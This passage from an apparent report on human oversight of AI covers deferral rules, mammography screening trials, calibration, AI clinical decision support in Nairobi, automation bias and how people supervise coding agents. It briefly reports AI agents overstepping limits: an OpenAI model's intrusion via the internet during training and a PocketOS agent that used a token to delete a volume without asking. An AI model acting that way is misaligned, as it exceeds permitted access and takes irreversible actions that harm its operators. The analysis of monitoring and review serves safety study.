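OpenAI is unlikely to face charges. The Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime and hadn't opened an investigation. The lack of an investigation doesn't settle whether the intrusion was legal, and Albanese avoided a reporter's question about it. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that governments should consider enforcing their existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones.

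A reporting deadline would help only if it were short and companies were looking for incidents. OpenAI took 29 days to report the incident after discovering it, which would have met HIPAA's 60-day limit, and a deadline that runs from discovery wouldn't have shortened the 54 days before it. Such a deadline could even favour a company that never reviews its agents' runs and so has nothing to report. Monitoring addresses the delay before discovery. OpenAI now monitors its models during training and triggers an alarm when they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. Kwon said this had allowed the company to alert the New South Wales government to another intrusion within 48 hours.

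## Sending uncertain cases to a human: breast screening in Sweden

OpenAI's new alarms go off after an agent has started to misuse the internet. A system can involve a person earlier through *deferral*, passing a case to a human instead of deciding or acting itself. Deferral works best when the system passes on only the cases where a human is likely to improve the outcome, so the developer has to find a way to identify those cases.

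Some of the best evidence on sending uncertain cases to a human comes from breast screening. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and many countries are short of radiologists. The MASAI trial in Sweden used an AI system to decide which mammograms would get a second reading.

### One radiologist or two

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Software assigned each woman to a group after her images had been taken, so neither she nor the radiographer knew which group she was in, though the radiologists did.

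In one group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other, a system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The developer had set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score, though 7.2% scored 10 in the trial. A 10 therefore means the examination is among the riskiest, not that the woman has cancer.

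The radiologists could see the scores. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious areas, which they were supposed to look at only after reading the images themselves. Their instructions were to recall women in roughly the top 1% for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of these women, so they were not just following the software.

A radiologist decided whether to recall each woman, but the score automatically determined whether her images were read once or twice, which made that choice an AI-driven action. A woman with cancer and a score of 6 had her images read once instead of twice, and if the radiologist missed the tumour, her next screening could be two years away.

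### What the trial found

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

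Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient, so finding more cancers isn't always a benefit. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

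That is a fall of 12%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI, and the upper limit of 18% narrowly meets that target. The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases".

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would have caused symptoms within two years, the reduction in interval cancers would probably have been much larger. Most of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, or never. Comparing the two groups at the next screening would help distinguish these possibilities.

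The trial also tested several changes at once. Radiologists in the AI group saw risk scores and marks on the images, and they did fewer second readings. The trial had no group in which radiologists saw the marks but two of them still read every examination. The results therefore support the procedure as a whole but don't show how much the sorting contributed. Lund University says many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the procedure.

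### High risk and high uncertainty

MASAI sorted women by risk, which is different from uncertainty. A mammogram with a large, obvious tumour shows a high risk with little doubt. A blurred image of dense tissue, in which the AI finds nothing suspicious but could easily have missed something, may get a low risk score although the uncertainty is high. MASAI's rule would send the first image to two readers and the second to one.

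This makes more sense than it first appears to. The error that a second reader is there to prevent is a missed cancer, and a radiologist can miss a cancer only if the woman has one. Results from the first 80,033 women, whom Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, analysed to check the trial's safety, show how concentrated the cancers were:

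| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

Even among women with a score of 10, screening found no cancer in about 93%. For a yes-or-no question, uncertainty is greatest when the probability is 50%. Breast cancer is so rare among screened women that its probability was only 28% even in the riskiest 1%. Because the probability stays below 50% in all these groups, uncertainty rises with risk. This would not hold in a clinic where most patients had already found a lump, because a 95% probability of cancer is a high risk with little uncertainty.

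A Dutch team sorted mammograms by uncertainty instead. Their AI estimated the probability of cancer and, separately, how uncertain that probability was. If the uncertainty was low, the AI alone decided whether to recall the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the images. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes how the team applied this rule to 41,469 old examinations, using half to set the thresholds and half to test them.

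The AI was certain enough to decide 38% of examinations. Under the rule, screening would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for two radiologists, and recalled almost the same number of women. The AI was better at telling cancers from normal images when it was certain.

This rule goes further than MASAI's because no human would read some women's mammograms. The evidence for it is also weaker, because the team tested it on cases that radiologists had already decided, so the AI didn't affect anyone's care. About 19% of the women recalled would have been recalled without a radiologist's involvement. Sarah Verboom, who worked on the study, said most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

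### When a review is worth its cost

The basic rule for deferral is more than 50 years old. C. K. Chow studied machines that read printed characters, which could either guess an unclear character or reject it. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for choosing between the two. In the version given by Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c. The machine should reject an input x if

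max_y P(y | x) ≤ 1 − c

The left side is the probability of the most likely answer, so the machine should reject whenever the probability of error is at least c. If c is 0.2, it should answer only when the most likely answer has a probability above 80%.

Costs in money work the same way. If a review costs h and an error costs E, a human should look at the case when the probability of error p is above h / E. This assumes that the human always puts the error right. In practice, a reviewer notices and stops only some errors, a share known as the *catch rate*, d. The two options then have these expected costs:

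- acting without review: p × E
- reviewing first: h + (1 − d) × p × E

The second line includes the errors that the reviewer misses. Review is cheaper when the first cost is higher than the second, which gives

p > h / (d × E)

E is the average cost of one error, given by the expected-loss formula r × C + (1 − r) × L. The table applies the rule to the earlier invented coding and clinical examples, assuming that a review costs 50 and catches 80% of errors.

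| | Coding action | Clinical action |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of one error (E) | 698 | 140,150 |
| Review pays if p is above | about 9% | about 0.045% |
| Average probability of error | 5% | 1% |
| Net saving from reviewing every action | −22 each | about 1,070 each |

Reviewing every coding action would waste money because the average error rate is below the threshold, but reviewing every clinical action would be well worth the cost because the average error rate is about 22 times the threshold. A single rule such as "ask a human whenever confidence is below 95%" would send too many coding actions for review and far too few clinical ones.

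### Busy reviewers and reviewers who make mistakes

A review costs more than the reviewer's salary because other patients wait while a doctor checks one renewal. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this delay in the calculation, so the threshold for review rises when the queue is long. If congestion increases h from 50 to 200, the thresholds rise to about 36% for the coding action and 0.18% for the clinical one. Even a busy hospital should therefore review the clinical action, but a busy software team should let more code through without review.

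In the same model, a reviewer can spend more or less time on each case. The best amount of time grows with the logarithm of the risk, so each doubling of the risk adds the same number of minutes.

Reviewers also introduce errors, such as rejecting a correct prescription. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) accounts for this by giving reviewed cases a fixed probability of still being wrong. If that probability is 0.5%, reviewing the clinical action is worthwhile only when p is above about 0.54%, which is 12 times the earlier threshold of 0.045%. The lower threshold is right only for a reviewer who almost never overturns a correct decision.

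Deferring to a person can make results worse. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that handing over a group of cases improves accuracy only if the person is right more often than the model on those cases. Comparing their overall accuracy isn't enough, because a model that is more accurate than the person on average may still be less accurate on the cases that are hard for it.

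When reviewers don't have time to check every case above the threshold, *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* recommends choosing the cases with the largest expected saving. Suppose a reviewer has time for either a coding action with a 20% chance of error or a clinical action with a 0.5% chance. With the costs above, reviewing the coding action saves about 62 and reviewing the clinical action saves about 510, so she should review the clinical one, even though the AI is 40 times less likely to be wrong about it.

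### Why severe actions need review by type

In principle, a hospital could still let the agent act alone whenever its estimated probability of error was below 0.045% and have it ask a doctor otherwise. This works only if the model has good *calibration*, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence, about 900 are correct.

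Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls "impossible in practice". This matters more at lower thresholds, where error rates are harder to verify. To show with 95% confidence that the coding agent's error rate is below 9% on the actions it would take alone, a tester needs about 32 independent cases without an error. To show that the clinical agent's error rate is below 0.045%, the tester needs about 6,700. In each of these cases, the model must have been confident enough to act alone, and someone must independently establish the right decision. A single error would raise the number for the clinical agent to about 10,600.

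Few models can be shown to be calibrated at a level that low. Severe and irreversible types of action should therefore always trigger review, regardless of the model's confidence. A prescription for a blood thinner would always go to a doctor, and an email containing a patient's chart would always wait for a member of staff. Dayos, the automation firm in IMDA's guidance, similarly sorted its helpdesk requests by severity and reversibility.

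The model's confidence is useful for choosing which actions to review when errors cost less. Suppose a fifth of the coding agent's actions have a 15% chance of error and the rest have a 2.5% chance, for an average of 5%. Reviewing the riskier fifth saves about 34 per action, while reviewing the others loses about 36 per action. If the model's estimates are off by a few percentage points, the company loses a little money.

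The right group for an action can change with the system around it. If nobody can undo the coding error, E rises to 50,000 and the threshold drops from 9% to about 0.13%. PocketOS was in roughly this position when its agent deleted a volume through a route with no delay. If the hospital could catch and reverse 99% of wrong clinical actions in time, the threshold would rise to about 2.5%. The average error rate would be below that, and the hospital could reasonably use confidence to choose which cases a doctor sees. Making an action easier to undo may cost less than paying people to approve it indefinitely.

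### Estimating a language model's uncertainty

An image classifier such as the Dutch team's produces a probability for each possible answer. A language model produces text and can word the same answer in many ways, so developers need other methods to estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong.

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. This *stated confidence* is easy to obtain and works with any model, but it isn't guaranteed to be accurate, because the model generates the number the same way it generates any other text. A stated confidence of 90% means the answer is 90% likely to be right only if someone has compared such numbers with results and found that they match.

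A developer can also ask the model the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. If nine of ten answers recommend renewing a prescription, the model is more likely to be right than if five do. But asking ten times costs about ten times as much, and the model may make the same mistake every time.

Simple matching has another problem, which is that "twice a day" and "every 12 hours" count as different answers. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, deals with this by first grouping answers that mean the same thing. It then measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

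H = −Σ p(g) × ln p(g)

Here p(g) is the share of answers in group g. Suppose ten answers all have different wording, but eight mean "twice a day" and two mean "once a day". Treating every wording as separate gives an entropy of 2.3, the highest possible for ten answers. Grouping them by meaning gives 0.5, which correctly reflects that most of the answers agree.

In the *Nature* tests, a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy without the grouping. The method detects answers that the model makes up differently each time. Farquhar and colleagues did not claim that it detects errors the model has learned and repeats consistently.

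*Conformal prediction* is the only one of these methods with a mathematical guarantee. A developer collects cases with known answers and records the probability the model assigned to the correct answer in each. With 999 such cases and a target of 95%, the cut-off is the 50th lowest of these probabilities, say 0.12. For a new patient, the system keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.12. If "renew" has 0.93 and "refuse" has 0.07, only "renew" remains and the system can act. If the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.20, both answers remain and the case goes to a human.

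The remaining set is guaranteed to include the correct answer at least 95% of the time, provided that new cases come from the same population as the old ones. But this is an average over all cases, including the deferred ones, so the system can be wrong in more than 5% of the cases it acts on. Suppose 800 of 1,000 cases end with a single answer and 200 go to a human. The system may exclude the right answer in 50 cases. If all 50 are among the 800 it acts on, more than 6% of its actions are wrong.

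The method also needs a lot of data for strict targets. For an error rate of 0.045%, it needs about 2,200 cases with known answers before it can rule out any answer. With fewer, it would send every case to a human. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) combines the method with costs. A case goes to a person unless exactly one answer remains, and the paper calculates how low the cost of a review must be for this to beat a simple cut-off on the model's probability.

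### How well confidence matches results

In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (2025), Omar, Agbareia and colleagues tested 12 language models on 1,965 multiple-choice medical questions. The weaker models tended to be more confident. GPT-4o answered 74% of the questions correctly with an average confidence of 63%, while the much smaller Qwen2-7B answered 46% correctly with an average confidence of 76%.

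The models were nearly as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, which was a more serious problem for deferral. The average gap in confidence between right and wrong answers ranged from 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Newer models have replaced all of these and answer more questions correctly, but higher accuracy doesn't by itself widen the gap.

Agents have a similar problem with whole tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some that succeeded 22% of the time predicted success 77% of the time. Although the agents knew less before starting a task, their estimates then tended to distinguish successes from failures better than their reviews afterwards. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested was overconfident,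 and several became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks.

Confidence in each step can also be a misleading guide to the whole task. If an agent takes 50 steps and has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, it gets them all right only about 61% of the time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation* makes the same point about documents, where confidence can be well calibrated for each piece of text but not for the whole document. Testers should therefore measure calibration for the decision that would trigger a review, such as "send this renewal".

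Overconfidence by itself is fairly easy to correct. If an agent reliably succeeds 22% of the time when it predicts 77%, a developer can replace the 77% with 22%. This doesn't help if the confidence is nearly the same for right and wrong answers, as it was in the medical test. A model that assigns 74% confidence to every answer and gets 74% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone choose which answers a doctor should check.

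### Learning when to defer

A fixed threshold depends on how likely the AI is to be wrong. It would be better to also consider how likely the human is to do better on the same case, and researchers have trained systems to do this. According to *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025), Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri showed in 2016 how to train a predictor and a deferral rule together, and Madras and colleagues included the human expert's decisions. Mozannar and Sontag later developed a method that learns both parts consistently. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) notes a 2023 proof that finding the best combination of predictor and deferral rule is NP-hard in general, even for simple linear models, so nobody knows an efficient way to solve the problem exactly.

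CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues at Google published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, works without retraining the AI. It used old cases with the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the eventual diagnosis to learn the ranges of scores in which clinicians did better than the AI. It then deferred new cases in those ranges to clinicians. Compared with the usual two readers, it would have reduced false alarms on British mammograms by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%.

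These results also came from past cases, so nobody knows whether radiologists would have read the images the same way if an AI had selected them. The learned rule depends on the clinicians in the data, so a hospital with less experienced radiologists might need to defer different cases, and it would have to collect its own records to find out which ones.

### Confident errors

Every method that relies on uncertainty fails when the model is wrong and confident, because the case never reaches a human. In one such case from the Dutch study, the AI gave a 52-year-old woman a low probability of cancer and classified the prediction as certain, so under the study's rule she would have been sent home. When she was actually screened, the first radiologist also saw nothing suspicious, but the second did, and she turned out to have an early cancer in a milk duct.

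The version of Transpara used in MASAI has a similar weakness. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, it gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. More than half of the women who later had an interval cancer would therefore have had just one reader under MASAI's rule. Some of these tumours were probably too small to see at the time, so a second reader wouldn't have found them all. A newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found, but the share for interval cancers barely changed, at 44.5%.

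Missing information can also produce confident errors. In the hypothetical Utah renewal, the AI had no information about the hospital stay, and everything it did have supported a renewal. Repeating the question ten times would have produced the same recommendation each time. The Utah office's proposed questions about bleeding would work better here than measuring the model's confidence.

### Unfamiliar patients

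Calibration also depends on the patients used to measure it. Suppose a model makes one decision for each of 10,000 patients and estimates a 1% chance of error each time. It is wrong for 20% of the 200 patients on dialysis and for 0.6% of everyone else. That is about 99 errors in total, so the model looks almost perfectly calibrated, but its error rate for dialysis patients is 20 times its estimate. Measuring calibration separately for dialysis patients would reveal this, if the hospital thought to check that group and had enough patients in it.

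Conformal prediction's guarantee fails for the same reason when a system moves to a hospital with different patients or equipment. MASAI used one make of mammography machine and one AI system in one Swedish region. Hernström and colleagues list this as a limitation and add that the trial did not record race or ethnicity. A programme elsewhere would need to check its own results before relying on the same cut-off to decide whether one or two readers examine a scan.

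Software failures are easier to handle safely when they are obvious. Transpara couldn't analyse 342 examinations because of a software failure, and two radiologists read those as usual. Doctronic's system, by contrast, turned patients away if it couldn't read a label. An unusual image is harder to handle when the software can process it and scores it with confidence. A separate program can compare each new case with the training data and send unusual ones to a human, but it may miss differences that its developers didn't expect.

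A hospital can find some of the remaining errors by having people review a random sample of the cases the AI rated with high confidence. If the true error rate among these cases is 1%, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error. For most of the patients sampled, the review isn't worth the effort, but without it the hospital would have little chance of learning that these cases were less safe than they appeared.

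## Whether the human catches the error: clinics in Nairobi

Sending a case to a doctor prevents harm only if the doctor notices the error. In the invented example of a clinical agent, the reviewer catches 80% of errors, but that figure was an assumption, and few organisations have measured their own. Some of the best evidence comes from a chain of clinics in Nairobi that uses AI to check its clinicians' decisions, and from experiments in which researchers deliberately gave doctors wrong AI advice.

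In the Nairobi clinics, a clinician decides on a treatment and software checks it for mistakes. If she ignores a correct warning, her patient is no worse off than if the tool didn't exist. But when an agent writes a prescription and a doctor checks it, the doctor can let through a mistake she might never have made herself.

### A traffic light in the patient record

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's model GPT-4o and works inside the clinics' record software. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. Whenever a clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to the model. The model returns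 a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

- Green means no concern and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical concern and opens a pop-up, which she has to acknowledge before she continues.

After acknowledging a red alert, she can still leave her decision unchanged, so even the strongest alert is advice.

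Penda's earlier version of the tool gave feedback only when clinicians asked for it, which they did in only about 60% of visits. The new version checks every visit. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a possible heart defect in an infant, which a specialist then confirmed. She said she would have missed it on any other day.

### Fewer errors in the notes

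From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The software ran silently for the other half, so researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but the 20,589 visits in their AI group and the 18,990 in the other add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The main results cover the period from 1 March, after staff had spent a month getting used to the tool. The error rates below follow from the reductions Korom and colleagues published.

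| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, reductions of this size would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits and treatment errors in about 29,000.

That would be a large benefit, but the doctors still found a treatment error in about half of the visits where clinicians had the tool. They found an error in 68% of visits where the tool's last rating of the treatment was red and in 34% where it was green, so the colours were informative but not reliable. A clinician who takes the green tick as proof that her treatment is right may stop looking for mistakes too early.

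The ratings are uncertain. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance would produce. The doctors didn't know which group they were rating, so their disagreement probably made the difference between the groups harder to see rather than creating it. A more serious problem is that the doctors saw only the notes. The tool prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study those who had it typically wrote about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for the others. If a clinician always examined children's ears but started recording the examination only after she got the tool, her care would seem to have improved even though it hadn't changed.

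Seventeen of the paper's 18 authors work for Penda or OpenAI. OpenAI also funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who rated the visits. Random assignment and blind rating limit how much these interests could have shaped the results, but independent replication would be valuable.

### Getting clinicians to respond

Penda tracked how often visits ended with an unresolved red alert. At first this happened in about 35–40% of visits in both groups, so seeing the alerts made almost no difference.

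Penda found that the software had become slow under heavy use, and engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Managers also coached clinicians individually, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to explain the tool, and told each clinician how her response to alerts compared with her peers'. The share of visits that ended in red fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, to 13% afterwards. Because Penda improved the software and coached its staff around the same time, the study can't show how much each contributed.

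Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first verdict was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, so they were avoiding some mistakes before the tool flagged them. But the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved had slipped back by the end of the study.

Ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts is risky because it treats every alert as correct. One clinician complained that the tool marked injections red even after she had recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. A clinician who wants a better ranking might follow such an alert even when it is wrong. Responding to alerts also takes time, and the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

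### No clear gain for patients

Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 38% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' reports are also an unreliable way to detect errors. Patients whose medicines the doctors judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted.

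Staff reported one death in each group as a safety concern. In the AI group, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after the tool had raised several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This was early in the first month, when alerts did not always appear, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. In the other group, a young adult with chest pain died after the software had produced red alerts that were hidden from clinicians in that group. Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable.

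*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial of whether the tool improves patients' health. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death.

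Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment could change the direction of the result because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. They designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller improvement.

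An expert panel again rated the notes higher when clinicians had the tool. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports this result in its headline, but the better notes and plans did not produce a measurable gain in health. This may be partly because most primary care patients recover even when their treatment is not ideal. The trial was more independent than the first study. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis. Two authors, however, hold stock options in Penda.

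The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and found 92% of them fully or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their response justified in only 28%. Unlike the first study, the trial used no extra incentives to make clinicians respond.

A warning prevents an error only if the tool raises it and the clinician acts on it. Suppose the tool flags 70% of serious errors. If clinicians act on 20% of its warnings, it prevents 14% of those errors, and if they act on 77%, it prevents about 54%. A better model could flag more errors, but Penda might gain more by getting its clinicians to act on the warnings they already receive.

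### When the advice is wrong

For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when Penda's Nairobi clinics were using the earlier version of the system. They found actively harmful AI recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the clinicians' final notes. The clinicians therefore kept out only 48 of the 115, or about 42%. In 118 records, the final notes fully removed a risk that was present in the clinician's first version.

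Penda's own staff had audited 100 cases from the earlier version and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of recommendations were harmful, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards. The outside doctors also judged that 99% of the AI's guidance agreed with local guidelines, so advice can evidently follow a guideline and still be harmful for a particular patient.

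Researchers can measure automation bias, or excessive trust in a machine's output, by planting errors in the advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Half received ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. The other half received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. All the doctors could ignore the advice and consult other sources.

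Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered advice scored 73.3%. Their top diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. The second group's averages include three cases in which the advice was unaltered. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group was right in only about 62% of the cases with wrong advice.

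The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether incorrect advice is worse than none. Another experiment tested this with 223 health professionals. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they had been without help.

An older experiment produced much larger effects. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3%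 and 45.5%.

| Who received wrong advice | How often they avoided the error |
|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists, simulated AI | 20% |
| Very experienced radiologists, simulated AI | 46% |
| Clinicians at Penda, real visits in 2024 | 42% |
| AI-trained doctors in Pakistan, written cases | about 62% (estimate) |

These figures measure somewhat different things, but all are below the 80% in the invented example. The experiments may overstate how often people catch errors in routine work, because errors were so common in them. A doctor who has approved 500 correct renewals in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

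Some evidence suggests that doctors don't trust the AI blindly. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, tested whether a classifier could tell the notes of doctors who had used the AI from those of doctors who hadn't. The classifier did little better than chance, so the doctors do not appear to have routinely copied the AI's assessments. However, the test didn't measure what doctors do in the rare cases where the AI is wrong.

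Expertise offers some protection, as it did for the radiologists, but it may also reduce what a doctor gains from AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not improve specialists' results. Much of the benefit disappeared when the model's answers were biased. So the doctors who gain most from AI advice seem to be the least able to notice when it is wrong.

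### How people supervise agents

People who supervise AI agents often have to approve many actions in a row. The software developer Willison argues that asking them to click "OK" every few steps won't make agents safe, because people get tired of confirming. The newsletter Resilient Cyber puts the approval rate for requests from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at 93%. That rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most requests may deserve approval. The share of harmful requests that people approve would be a better measure.

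The February 2026 Anthropic study that estimated that 0.8% of agent actions appear irreversible also reported how people supervise agents. It used a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or opening a file) made by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. It also used sessions in Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a whole task.

In the sample of tool calls, 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Human involvement fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for highly complex ones. Approving every step is less practical when a task has many steps, so people may supervise least closely on the tasks where mistakes are hardest to spot.

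Anthropic also had its model Claude rate each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, then averaged the ratings over groups of similar calls. Most calls were low-risk. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records was among the riskier groups, averaging 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6 for risk. The higher risk rating for medical records makes sense because nobody can undo a disclosure.

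The Claude Code data show how supervision changes with experience:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acts without asking for approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | about 9% |

A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors users catch. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or make a correction (32%), but also because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). The study doesn't report how many harmful actions they missed.

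On the most complex tasks, Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In about 35% of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval for an action. Asking can bring in a person who wasn't watching, but only when the agent recognises that it is unsure. The PocketOS agent, by its own account, guessed that its deletion was safe and didn't ask.

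The study's main weakness is that Claude made the ratings. Anthropic checked some of them by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it detected no human involvement but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The 73% is therefore an upper bound. Anthropic couldn't always tell real actions from tests, and it couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed an action later. The data cover one company's models, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering.

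An assessor who judges each call separately can also miss a dangerous sequence. At PocketOS, the agent read a file containing a token, then used the token to delete a volume. The first step looks harmless unless the assessor knows about the second. The same problem arises when an agent opens a chart and later emails a summary to the wrong person.

The averages also can't be combined to show how many irreversible actions had no human involved. About 8,000 calls in the sample (0.8%) appeared irreversible. If the whole sample's rate of 27% applied to them, about 2,200 would have had no human involved. But companies may supervise such actions more or less closely than others, so the true number could be anywhere from zero to 8,000.

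Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action, because this could add friction without making agents safer. The company sells agents and would benefit if governments followed this advice, though its argument is consistent with the evidence on fatigue. The argument applies best to software, where people can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic acknowledges that checking an agent's work in medicine may take much more effort.

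### What a reviewer leaves behind

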